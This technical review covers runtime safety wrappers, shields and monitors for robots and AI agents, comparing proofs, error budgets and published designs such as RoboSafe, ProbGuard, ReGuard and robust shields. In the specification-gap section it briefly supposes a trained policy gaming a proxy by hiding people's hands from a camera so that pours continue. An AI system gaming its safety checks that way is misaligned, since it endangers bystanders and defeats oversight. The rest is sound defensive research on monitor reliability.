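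According to *CESAR* (2023), a paper on automatically deriving safe control rules, a fallback controller is usually meant to bring the system to a state where it can safely come to a full stop. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on safety proofs for AI systems, adds that nobody should simply disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use. In some tasks, the robot must never stop. Wang, Cohen and colleagues give the example of a vehicle on a race track whose speed must stay above 0.1 m/s, so its fallback has to keep steering around the track.

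The fallback also has to work without the missing evidence. A humanoid that loses its cameras can't walk to the nearest clear spot, but it may still be able to crouch using the sensors in its joints. Even crouching could injure a toddler at its feet, so the wrapper has to check the space around the robot before the cameras fail and allow for how far a toddler could have moved since that check.

### The induction proof

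Let $x_t$ be the true state at step $t$, and $B_t$ the set of states that the wrapper can't rule out. Let $F(s,u)$ be the set of states that could follow if the robot takes action $u$ in state $s$. The safe set $S$ contains no state from the forbidden set $D$. The wrapper permits an action $u$ only if

$$F(s,u) \subseteq S \quad \text{for every } s \in B_t.$$

If the policy's command fails this test, the wrapper sends a backup action that passes. The proof then goes from one step to the next:

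1. The robot starts in the safe set, so $x_0 \in S$.
2. Suppose that $x_t \in S$ at some step $t$. Because a safe action remains available from every permitted state, at least one action passes the test.
3. The wrapper sends an action $u_t$ that passes. It does so even if the policy's command fails, the check runs late or evidence is missing, because the decision arrives in time and the fallback is safe.
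4. The motors carry out $u_t$ and nothing else, because no command can bypass the check.
5. The set of possible states contains the true one, so the test covered $x_t$, and $F(x_t,u_t) \subseteq S$.
6. The predicted next states include the real one, so $x_{t+1} \in F(x_t,u_t)$, and therefore $x_{t+1} \in S$.
7. The same argument applies at step $t+1$ and at every step after that. The robot never leaves $S$, so it never enters $D$. If $D$ contains the harms that matter, none of them occurs.

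Suppose the cart moves at 3 m/s, brakes at up to 1 m/s², and has a wrapper that checks ten times a second. The sensor reads 4.7 m to the wall and may be off by 0.1 m in either direction, but the wrapper has exact values for the speed and braking limit. The safe set contains the states in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance.

If the policy's command is to keep the speed constant, the cart would cover 0.3 m before the next check. It would then be between 4.3 and 4.5 m from the wall and need 4.5 m to stop, so the wrapper rejects the command. With full braking, the cart slows to 2.9 m/s and covers 0.295 m. At least 4.305 m remain, and the cart needs 4.205 m to stop, so full braking passes the test.

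Under full braking, the cart's stopping distance and its distance to the wall shrink by the same amount. Full braking therefore passes the check at every later step too, and the cart stops at least 0.1 m from the wall. A later sensor reading may indicate a distance too short to be in the safe set, but the wrapper can discard that distance because the earlier checks have ruled it out.

Like the theorem by Wan, Xie and colleagues, this proof holds for any policy that can't change the wrapper, the robot's body or how people behave around it in ways the model doesn't cover.

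### How small the error probabilities must be

No engineer can be certain that all these conditions hold at every step. Suppose the chance that at least one of them fails is at most one in a million per step. At ten steps a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, and adding up the chances gives

$$36{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 0.036.$$

The chance of a failure within an hour is therefore at most 3.6%, whether or not the steps are independent. After about 28 hours, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

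To limit the chance of a failure to one in a million per hour, the designer needs

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{36{,}000} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-11}$$

per step. This budget has to cover missed obstacles, wrong predictions, late decisions and broken hardware together. Testing can't easily confirm such a small number. By the rule for clean audits, an engineer would need about three million hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340 years with one robot.

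Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula. If a world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, and a policy provably meets the specification in the model, the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For the hour above, the chance of failure is then at most 3.54% instead of 3.6%. This slightly lower bound requires $\epsilon$ to limit the chance of an error at each step given that the earlier steps had none.

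Both bounds can be far too pessimistic when errors cluster. Suppose an outdated map affects one hour in a million, and every step of that hour. The chance of using the outdated map is then one in a million for each step and also one in a million for each hour, so the true hourly risk is 36,000 times smaller than the bound. For errors like this, it makes more sense to estimate how often a fault begins than how many steps it affects.

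Redundant sensors can make the budget easier to meet. Two detectors with independent errors would meet it even if each missed an obstacle with probability $5.3 \times 10^{-6}$ per step. Dalrymple and colleagues give this kind of calculation for a self-driving car that detects objects with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). But fog can affect cameras and lidar at the same time, so their errors are not independent.

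The filter with the escape plan handles uncertainty by surrounding its planned path with a tube that widens over time. The true path stays inside the tube with a chosen probability, and the plan must keep the whole tube clear of obstacles. A higher probability requires a wider tube, which can make a narrow doorway impassable.

### The specification gap

The proof shows that the robot stays out of $D$, but it can't show that $D$ contains everything people would count as harm. Some harms are routine to define. Dalrymple and colleagues mention collision avoidance for robots, and rules that keep a drone or a medical device within a safe range. They also point out that a whole system's behaviour can be easier to specify than that of its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian that covers every possible image, but an engineer can require that a car doesn't hit anything.

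Specifications for household robots are harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, give one as carrying out diverse tasks and navigating safely around people, "ensuring no harm comes to humans". No program can check that goal until someone defines harm in terms of things the robot can measure or predict. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases.

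Designers can use something measurable as a proxy for harm. For hot drinks, the proxy might be the camera detecting a hand within 20 cm of the spout. This could work well until someone trains the policy to complete as many pours as possible with the wrapper in place. The policy might then learn to hold the kettle where it hides people's hands from the camera. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people or machines optimise for it.

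A stricter proxy would help. If the wrapper permits a pour only when the camera has a clear view of an uncovered mug, hiding the hand also hides the mug and stops the pour. But somebody has to anticipate this case, along with others involving steam, a cat, or a guest who drinks from the mug before the tea has cooled. A verifier can find contradictions between written rules, and a language model can suggest cases the rules don't cover. Neither can confirm that the rules cover every case, so independent checks of real outcomes are still necessary after the proof.

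### A robot that can still do its job

A wrapper can meet all seven conditions by blocking every action, as long as the robot starts in a state where doing nothing is safe, such as switched off. A useful wrapper therefore needs an eighth condition: for each task the robot should be able to do, some sequence of permitted actions completes it. Control engineers call this a reach-avoid problem, because the robot has to reach a goal while avoiding the forbidden set.

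Meeting the other conditions makes this one harder to meet. A designer can make the proof more likely to apply by forbidding more states, assuming larger sensor errors or predicting a wider range of outcomes, but each of these changes leaves the robot fewer permitted actions.

For example, suppose the wrapper for Or's warehouse robot has to assume that a person may step out 0.3 m ahead at any moment. With the robot's delay, brakes and margin unchanged, its speed $v$ has to satisfy

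$$0.25\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.2 \le 0.3,$$

which limits it to about 0.29 m/s. The robot would need almost six minutes for a 100 m aisle that takes it 83 seconds at 1.2 m/s. Barriers along the shelves would let the designer drop the assumption and keep the speed.

Some of the lost usefulness comes from how the safe set is computed rather than from the danger. The largest safe set contains every state from which the robot can avoid harm, and a filter that uses it intervenes only when it has to. Many methods find a smaller set because it's easier to compute, so their filters sometimes intervene unnecessarily. Wang, Cohen and colleagues therefore measure task progress as well as safety when they compare filters.

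### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar set of requirements for AI systems in general, which they call "guaranteed safe AI". Their approach combines a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that either proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability of a violation.

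The specification corresponds to the forbidden set. The world model corresponds to both the possible states and the predictions, because it has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor that detects when the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system that can then take over.

They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system, and one of their comparisons is with bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade. They attribute the improvement to a better theoretical understanding of engineering.

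In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. He notes that structural engineers also use models, but the results are estimates of how likely a structure is to fail. If he is right, the bridges show the value of good models more than of proofs.

Dickson's main example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Self-driving cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash either, despite heavy investment. He concludes that we can hope at most for guarantees about rough approximations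 of a system's behaviour over short periods.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, and he would rather researchers put that effort into working out which threats they face.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original paper, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. The reply also argues that we don't have to choose between certainty and mere estimates, because a proof can establish that the chance of a failure is at most 1%.

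The reply argues that guarantees over short periods can be enough. In a design called black-box simplex, the verifier repeatedly checks, as the system runs, that a simpler controller could still rescue the system for the next two steps or so. It doesn't have to prove that the main controller will always be safe. This is the same idea as recursive feasibility. As the induction proof shows, a guarantee that covers one step is enough if it also ensures that the next step will have one.

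That answers the objection about time, but the objection about the world model is harder to dismiss. An engineer can measure the cart's brakes on wet and dry floors and add a margin. The reply's example of a good abstraction, Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, is less reassuring. The robot learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but by the reply's own account, the approximation has no certified error bound.

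People are the hardest part of the model. Dickson doubts that anyone can model human bodies and minds precisely enough for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest avoiding the need for such precision. Their model would include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the system would have to be safe for all of them. The wrapper for the kettle could assume only that a hand moves at up to 2 m/s in any direction. If the last water lands 0.5 seconds after the robot starts to tip the kettle back, the wrapper can permit a pour only when no hand is within 1 m of the stream.

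This needs no theory of why people move their hands, but it would prevent the robot from pouring tea at a table where people are sitting. A valve in the spout that cut the delay to 0.25 seconds would reduce the distance to 50 cm. According to the reply itself, guaranteed safe AI is better suited to power grids and supply chains than to problems that depend on what individual people do. By that standard, a robot arm in a fenced factory cell is a much better candidate for a proof than one in a family's kitchen.

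## How close do existing designs come?

Existing wrappers meet some of the seven conditions for soundness and assume or neglect the rest. For moving machines, engineers have made the most progress on ensuring that a safe action always remains available, using filters that plan an escape before they let the robot move.

### Filters that plan an escape

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such filters. All three need a backup controller and a set of final states in which that controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For the cart, the backup controller could brake fully, and the final states could be those in which the cart is stopped clear of traffic.

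A filter with a backup control barrier function calculates what would happen if the backup controller took over immediately. A state counts as safe if the robot would then avoid all harm and reach a final state within a set time. The filter keeps the robot in such states by sending the permitted command closest to the one the policy chose, so it can adjust a command slightly instead of rejecting it.

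Model predictive shielding lets the policy keep control for one update interval only if the backup controller could take over safely at the end of it.

A filter called gatekeeper tries many switching times instead of one. It calculates

$$T_S^* = \max\{\,T_S \in [0, T_H] : \mathrm{Valid}(x, T_S) = 1\,\},$$

where $x$ is the current state and $T_H$ is the latest switching time it considers. $\mathrm{Valid}$ equals 1 if the robot would stay safe while following the policy for a time $T_S$ and then the backup controller into a final state. The policy keeps control as long as $T_S^*$ is greater than zero.

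Suppose the cart is 1 m long, moves at 1 m/s and needs 0.5 m to stop. It is approaching a lane 2 m wide, and a forklift will come down the lane in 6 seconds. When the front of the cart is 0.5 m from the lane, model predictive shielding makes it brake, because braking any later would leave it standing in the forklift's path. Gatekeeper lets the cart cross, because it finds that the cart can keep going for 3.5 seconds, clear the lane and then brake.

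Kim, Menon and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy in control wherever model predictive shielding does, because gatekeeper tests the same early switch. They compared the filters in two simulations, with five trials each. In one, a robot had to get down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's only shelter was a pocket at the side. In the other, a car drove along a clear highway lane with another vehicle in the next lane.

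| Filter | Hallway: time under the policy's control | Hallway: reached the goal | Highway: time under the policy's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

With the first two filters, the robot in the hallway kept retreating to the pocket, and the car changed lanes unnecessarily. All three filters were fast enough, averaging 1 to 28 milliseconds of computing time.

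The guarantee holds only if the filter's model is accurate along the whole approved path. In the hallway, this path could extend 22 seconds ahead, with up to 10 seconds under the policy and 12 under the backup controller. Forecasting that far is reasonable for an obstacle moving at a constant speed, but a person can turn round in one second. If a second forklift enters the lane while the cart is crossing, the approved plan may no longer be safe. So gatekeeper interferes less than the other filters partly because it relies on longer forecasts.

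Kim, Menon and colleagues note that all three filters depend on the backup controller and the model. The filters also take the robot's state as known and the forbidden set as given.

### Rules that depend on the scene

RoboGuard, the plan checker by Ravichandran and colleagues, uses a language model to derive constraints for each scene from general rules, so it doesn't need a fixed forbidden set. Its proof guarantees that an approved plan satisfies those constraints.

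The proof doesn't cover how the robot carries out the plan. An approved step such as "pour water into the mug" may still go wrong if the arm misses the mug, or if someone reaches for it after RoboGuard has checked the plan. The constraints may also be incomplete. In the comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues, RoboGuard stopped few harmful requests outright.

*RoboSafe* (2025) presents a wrapper that checks each high-level action, such as "turn on the microwave", just before the robot takes it. One part of RoboSafe looks back over earlier steps. When a task begins, a vision-language model reads the instruction and infers rules about the order of actions:

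- A prerequisite must come before a risky action, such as taking the fork out before starting the microwave.
- An obligation must follow within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove.
- An adjacent action must follow immediately.

If the robot is about to break one of these rules, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and then lets the original plan continue. This makes it similar to an edit automaton and able to do more than a wrapper that only blocks. But it counts steps instead of seconds, so a robot that stands idle beside a lit stove never reaches the deadline.

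The other part looks ahead. The vision-language model lists the visible objects with properties such as sharpness, and RoboSafe retrieves the three most relevant cases from its memory. The model then writes short code conditions that describe when the action would be dangerous. If any condition is true, RoboSafe blocks the action.

Its developers tested it in a simulator on three household agent designs, all using GPT-4o. The table shows the average results across the three agents.

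| Guard | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed | Long tasks with a safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% | 10% |
| ThinkSafe | 8% | 24% | 6% |
| GuardAgent | 54% | 54% | 9% |
| AgentSpec | 66% | 91% | 9% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% | 37% |

RoboSafe did much better than the other guards, but nearly two thirds of the long tasks still had no safe plan. RoboSafe's eight starting examples also came from the same benchmark as the test tasks, although from a separate part of it.

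Wang, Wang and colleagues got far less favourable results. In their tests, RoboSafe stopped 75% or 91% of harmless requests, depending on the planner. The two teams used different instructions, which may explain some of the difference. The independent test is probably the better guide to how RoboSafe would do on new tasks.

The teams also report different delays. *RoboSafe* reports 0.15 seconds for checking and carrying out an action, compared with 0.13 seconds without a guard. The 20-millisecond difference is too short for a call to a large vision-language model, so the figure probably covers only running the finished conditions. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured a delay of 22.8 seconds per task.

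RoboSafe has no formal guarantee, and the quality of its rules depends on the model that writes them. It adds new cases to its memory if their code runs without errors, so a mistaken rule that runs can be stored and influence later decisions. In two tasks on a real robot arm, RoboSafe stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden cube on a figure lying below. Stopping was a good response in both cases, but it isn't in every task.

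### Estimating the chance of harm

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a wrapper that intervenes when harm becomes likely, even if no rule is about to break. A designer first chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs go from one combination of facts to another. If the runs visited combination $i$ a total of $n_i$ times and went from there to combination $j$ in $n_{ij}$ cases, the estimated probability of that step is

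$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of combinations that the designer considers possible next. The added 1 prevents ProbGuard from treating a possible step as impossible just because nobody has seen it. For example, if none of 30 visits led to a fire and there are three possible next combinations, the estimate for a fire is 1/33, or 3%.

ProbGuard uses these estimates to calculate the chance that the robot will never reach an unsafe combination. If that chance falls below a threshold, it either stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both responses with a GPT-4o-mini agent on simulated household tasks.

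| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest stopping threshold, at least 87% of runs ended with neither harm nor a finished task. Stopping runs at random would reduce harm and completed tasks by the same proportion. A threshold of 0.5 did only somewhat better, removing 47% of the unsafe runs and 31% of the completed tasks. The warnings removed 65% of the unsafe runs and 20% of the completed tasks. They worked better because the agent could change its plan and continue, but the agent can also ignore them.

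In simulated driving with a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no alarms on safe drives, but its warnings in seven dangerous scenarios came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. Each check took about 0.1 seconds, so a warning with a lead of 0.01 seconds would come too late to be useful. The false-alarm rate rose to 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also prove that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated chance of staying safe is probably close to the true one. For the household tasks, certifying an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs per model. They used 30 runs per task and say they aimed to test whether the warnings were useful, not to certify the models.

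The proof would also assume that the chosen facts contain everything relevant to the next step. If the chance of a fire depends on how much oil is in the pan, and the facts leave this out, the estimate can be wrong no matter how many runs are recorded. The probabilities also describe the agent that produced the runs. A new agent might leave the kitchen more often, so its owner would need to record new runs.

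### Learning when to take over

An engineer can also train a fallback policy and a monitor together, as Pandya, Bland and colleagues do with ReGuard in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They start from the observation that refusing to act can itself be dangerous, for example when a self-driving car approaches an obstacle and the system does not steer.

ReGuard's training is based on a margin $\ell(s)$, the distance between the state $s$ and failure. For a car, this can be the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road. The value of a situation $z$, as the guardrail represents it, is the smallest future margin under the best possible policy:

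$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s_t).$$

If $V$ is negative, no policy can prevent failure. The cart 3 m from the wall at 3 m/s has a positive margin at that moment but a negative value, because it can't stop in time. ReGuard learns to approximate this value for each possible action by trial and error in a simulator. If the policy's proposed action has a positive value, ReGuard allows it. Otherwise, ReGuard substitutes the action selected by its fallback policy.

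Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model in this way to steer a simulated car at constant speed, using only a written description of the obstacles. When the fallback policies drove the whole way, ReGuard's policy reached the goal safely in 77.3% of trials and failed in 18.8%. A comparable guardrail with access to the simulation's exact state succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, without this training and with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%.

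The monitor was less reliable. It approved 44% of the actions from which ReGuard's fallback policy would have failed to recover. It therefore did not meet the main requirement for using an imperfect fallback, that the monitor correctly predicts when the fallback will work.

The timing of an intervention also matters. Pandya and colleagues trained a version of the text guard Llama Guard to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate collision. They combined it with a fallback policy that had succeeded in 81.9% of trials when it drove the whole way. The combination hardly improved on the unguarded agents, because by the time the guard predicted a collision, it was usually unavoidable.

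Used alone, the Llama Guard version had the lowest failure rate, but only because each alarm it raised ended the simulation, when a real car would still have been moving at 10 m/s.

In another test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a language model that stood in for a human driver, with the correct steering direction supplied in its prompt. This reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the simulated driver followed only advice that seemed urgent, the rate fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. A wrapper that can only advise doesn't control which commands reach the motors.

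ReGuard has no proof that its learned values are close to the true ones. Pandya and colleagues also note that training requires a simulator with reliable information about harm, and that each guardrail covers one fixed definition of failure. A simulator can easily measure the distance to an obstacle, but simulating everything that could hurt someone in a kitchen is much harder.

### A certificate of zero risk that was wrong

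*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) shows how calculating risk from the logs that agents already produce can go badly wrong, and proposes a remedy. All the tests used a simulated grid or software tools in a file system, and none used a robot.

Their wrapper, which they call a shield, lists the permitted actions in each state. It comes with a certificate, an upper limit on the chance that any agent restricted to these actions does irreversible harm within a set number of steps. If $D(s)$ is the set of permitted actions in state $s$ and $P$ gives the probabilities of what happens next, the worst-case risk over $k$ steps is

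$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

The risk is 1 in harmful states and 0 once the agent has handed over to a human. The formula therefore finds the most dangerous permitted action at each step.

However, $P$ is unknown. The simplest approach is to treat the frequencies in the logs as exact. Suppose a household robot always takes metal out of the microwave before pressing start. Its logs contain no case of starting the microwave with metal inside, so this approach gives the resulting fire a probability of zero. The calculated risk is then zero for every permitted action, so the shield forbids nothing, even if a different policy later tries to start the microwave with a fork inside.

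Baheri and Wei tested this approach in the file system. They recorded 4,000 runs of a careful agent that never took either of the two dangerous routes, such as changing permissions on live files before getting confirmation. They built several shields from the same logs and tested each against an adversary that searched for the most harmful actions the shield permitted. The table gives averages over 200 repetitions.

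| Shield | Certified risk | Actual risk with the adversary | Share of state-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats logged frequencies as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | none given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Robust | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

The first shield certified zero risk, blocked no actions and failed every time. Its certificate would have been correct for the careful agent that produced the logs, but it was wrongly applied to agents that behave differently.

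The robust shield considers every set of probabilities that the logs can't rule out, and then calculates the risk using the worst one. For an action with $n$ logged uses and $k$ possible outcomes, the probabilities may differ from the logged frequencies by a total of up to

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^k - 2)\,R}{\delta}},$$

where $R$ is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the certificate is invalid. For example, suppose $R = 100$, $\delta = 0.05$, and an action has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful. If 4,000 logged uses caused no harm, $\beta$ is about 0.064. The calculation then has to allow for a harm rate of up to half of this, or 3.2%.

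If the logs contain too few uses of an action, the shield allows for any combination of probabilities over the possible outcomes. In the microwave example, it would allow for the possibility that starting the microwave with metal inside always causes a fire, so it would forbid that action. The designer doesn't need logs of fires, but needs to list fire as a possible outcome. If fire isn't listed, the robust shield can also issue a false certificate of zero risk.

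Baheri and Wei generated 200 sets of logs in the grid, where the true probabilities were known, and the certificate was valid for all of them. It was also conservative. In one example, the certified risk was 7.2% when the true worst case was 0.9%, and the shield forbade about half of all moves.

They then used the file-system shield with one scripted agent and six agents based on Qwen2.5 language models. Without the shield, harm occurred in up to 84.7% of runs, depending on the agent. With it, none of the 1,050 runs ended in harm, and they didn't have to rebuild the shield for the new agents. One model's task success rate also rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. When the shield blocked an action that needed confirmation, this model got the confirmation. These runs could only reveal the kinds of harm that the shield was designed to prevent.

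Several of the assumptions would be difficult to meet on a robot:

- Stopping is always safe. This is reasonable for software that hands over to a human, but not for an arm holding a tilted kettle.
- The shield has the correct state. A program can look up whether it has permission to write to a file, but a robot may not detect a fork under a napkin.
- The listed facts contain everything in the past that affects what happens next. A statistical test detected the problem when Baheri and Wei removed an important fact, but passing such a test doesn't prove that the list is complete.

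The robust shield's main advantage for robotics is that its treatment of missing data reduces the risk of certifying dangerous actions as safe. A robot maker faces this risk when its logs come from careful demonstrators who never tried those actions.

### Should safety be part of the policy's training?

Researchers also disagree about whether wrappers are the right place for safety. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that robots with large pretrained models need separate safety modules. They distinguish between physical safety (such as avoiding collisions), whether a decision is appropriate in its context, and whether people find the robot's behaviour predictable and trustworthy. A motion filter can't tell when handing someone a knife may be dangerous, and a language model is too slow to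 prevent a collision. They therefore want several specialised modules, including one that checks every command and that the policy can't bypass.

*Beyond alignment*, by Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, argues for context-aware safety because the same act can be harmless in one situation and harmful in another. This is compatible with modules that take context into account, but it also suggests a reason to train the policy itself to behave safely. A VLA receives the camera images at every step, while a wrapper may get only a list of objects or distances and, by the error bound, can't make up for information it doesn't receive.

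A well-trained policy could also find a safer way to do the task. If a hand covers the mug, the policy could wait or put the kettle down, whereas a simple filter can only alter or block the pour. The wrapper's mistakes also lead to harm less often if the policy proposes fewer harmful acts. Suppose a policy proposes something harmful in 1% of tasks and the wrapper misses 10% of these cases, so that harm occurs in one task in 1,000. If training reduces the 1% to 0.1% and the wrapper still misses 10%, harm occurs in one task in 10,000.

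Kim, Chen and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can considerably improve a model's usual behaviour. In Kim's crowd simulation, adding a safety penalty to the policy's training reduced collisions whether or not a filter was used.

Their main objection is that training does not stop a dangerous command from reaching the motors when the policy fails. Real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic accidents, so a policy may have had little training on the situations that matter most. Training may also not reduce harmful proposals enough, even with the wrapper in place. If the remaining ones are subtle and the wrapper misses half of them, the rate in the example rises from one task in 10,000 to one in 2,000.

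Karne and Balaji's results also suggest that a language model could lose its safety training when engineers turn it into a robot policy. In their tests, signals of harmful intent were weaker in the robot models than in the language models they were built from. But nobody had trained these policies to avoid harmful requests in robot tasks, so the results don't show that such training would fail.

Supporters of trained-in safety can reply that separating the wrapper from the policy doesn't solve the problem of rare accidents. RoboSafe and ReGuard rely on learned models, which can fail in unfamiliar situations just as a policy can. Even a barrier that can't be bypassed won't prevent a harmful act that its rules allow.

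This reply works against learned wrappers, but less well against simple physical limits. An engineer can analyse a distance check or a speed limit without understanding the policy, and the check stays valid when someone replaces the policy. Nobody can currently give a comparable guarantee for a large learned policy. This is a good reason to require a separate check on the commands of any robot that can seriously injure someone, even if its policy has had excellent safety training. It would be an overstatement to call such a check necessary for a small, slow arm with soft fingers.

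The argument for a separate check doesn't show that a collection of modules is enough. The modules may share a camera or leave a gap between their rules, and someone still has to test them together. Training can reduce how often the robot depends on the modules.

### How the designs compare

In the table, "assumed" means the design takes the condition as given, and "learned" means a trained model approximates it, with no proven limit on the error. GUARDIAN does more than any of these designs to cover the possible states, but only for small systems.

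| Condition | Backup-based filters | RoboGuard | RoboSafe | ProbGuard | ReGuard | Baheri and Wei's robust shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every motor command passes the check | assumed | no, checks plans | no, checks high-level actions | no, if it only warns | assumed | assumed, for software actions |
| The forbidden set contains the harms that matter | assumed | depends on a language model | depends on a vision-language model | assumed | assumed | assumed |
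| The possible states include the true one | assumed | assumed | no | assumed | learned | assumed |
| The predicted next states include the real one | assumed | no | depends on a vision-language model | estimated from 30 runs per task | learned | yes, with 95% confidence, if the listed facts and outcomes are complete |
| A safe action remains available | yes, if the model is accurate | no | no | no | learned | assumed, by stopping |
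| The decision arrives in time | yes, in simulation | only before the plan starts | too slow for motor commands | sometimes too late | tested only in simulation | assumed |
| Missing evidence leads to a safe fallback | partly, since the backup controller still needs the state | no | no | no | partly, since the fallback is learned | only for gaps in the logs |
| The robot can still do its job | depends on the backup controller | 3% of harmless requests stopped | 89% of harmless tasks completed, or 11% in an independent test | 48% of tasks completed with warnings | 77% of simulated drives completed | 99% of tasks completed by a scripted agent |
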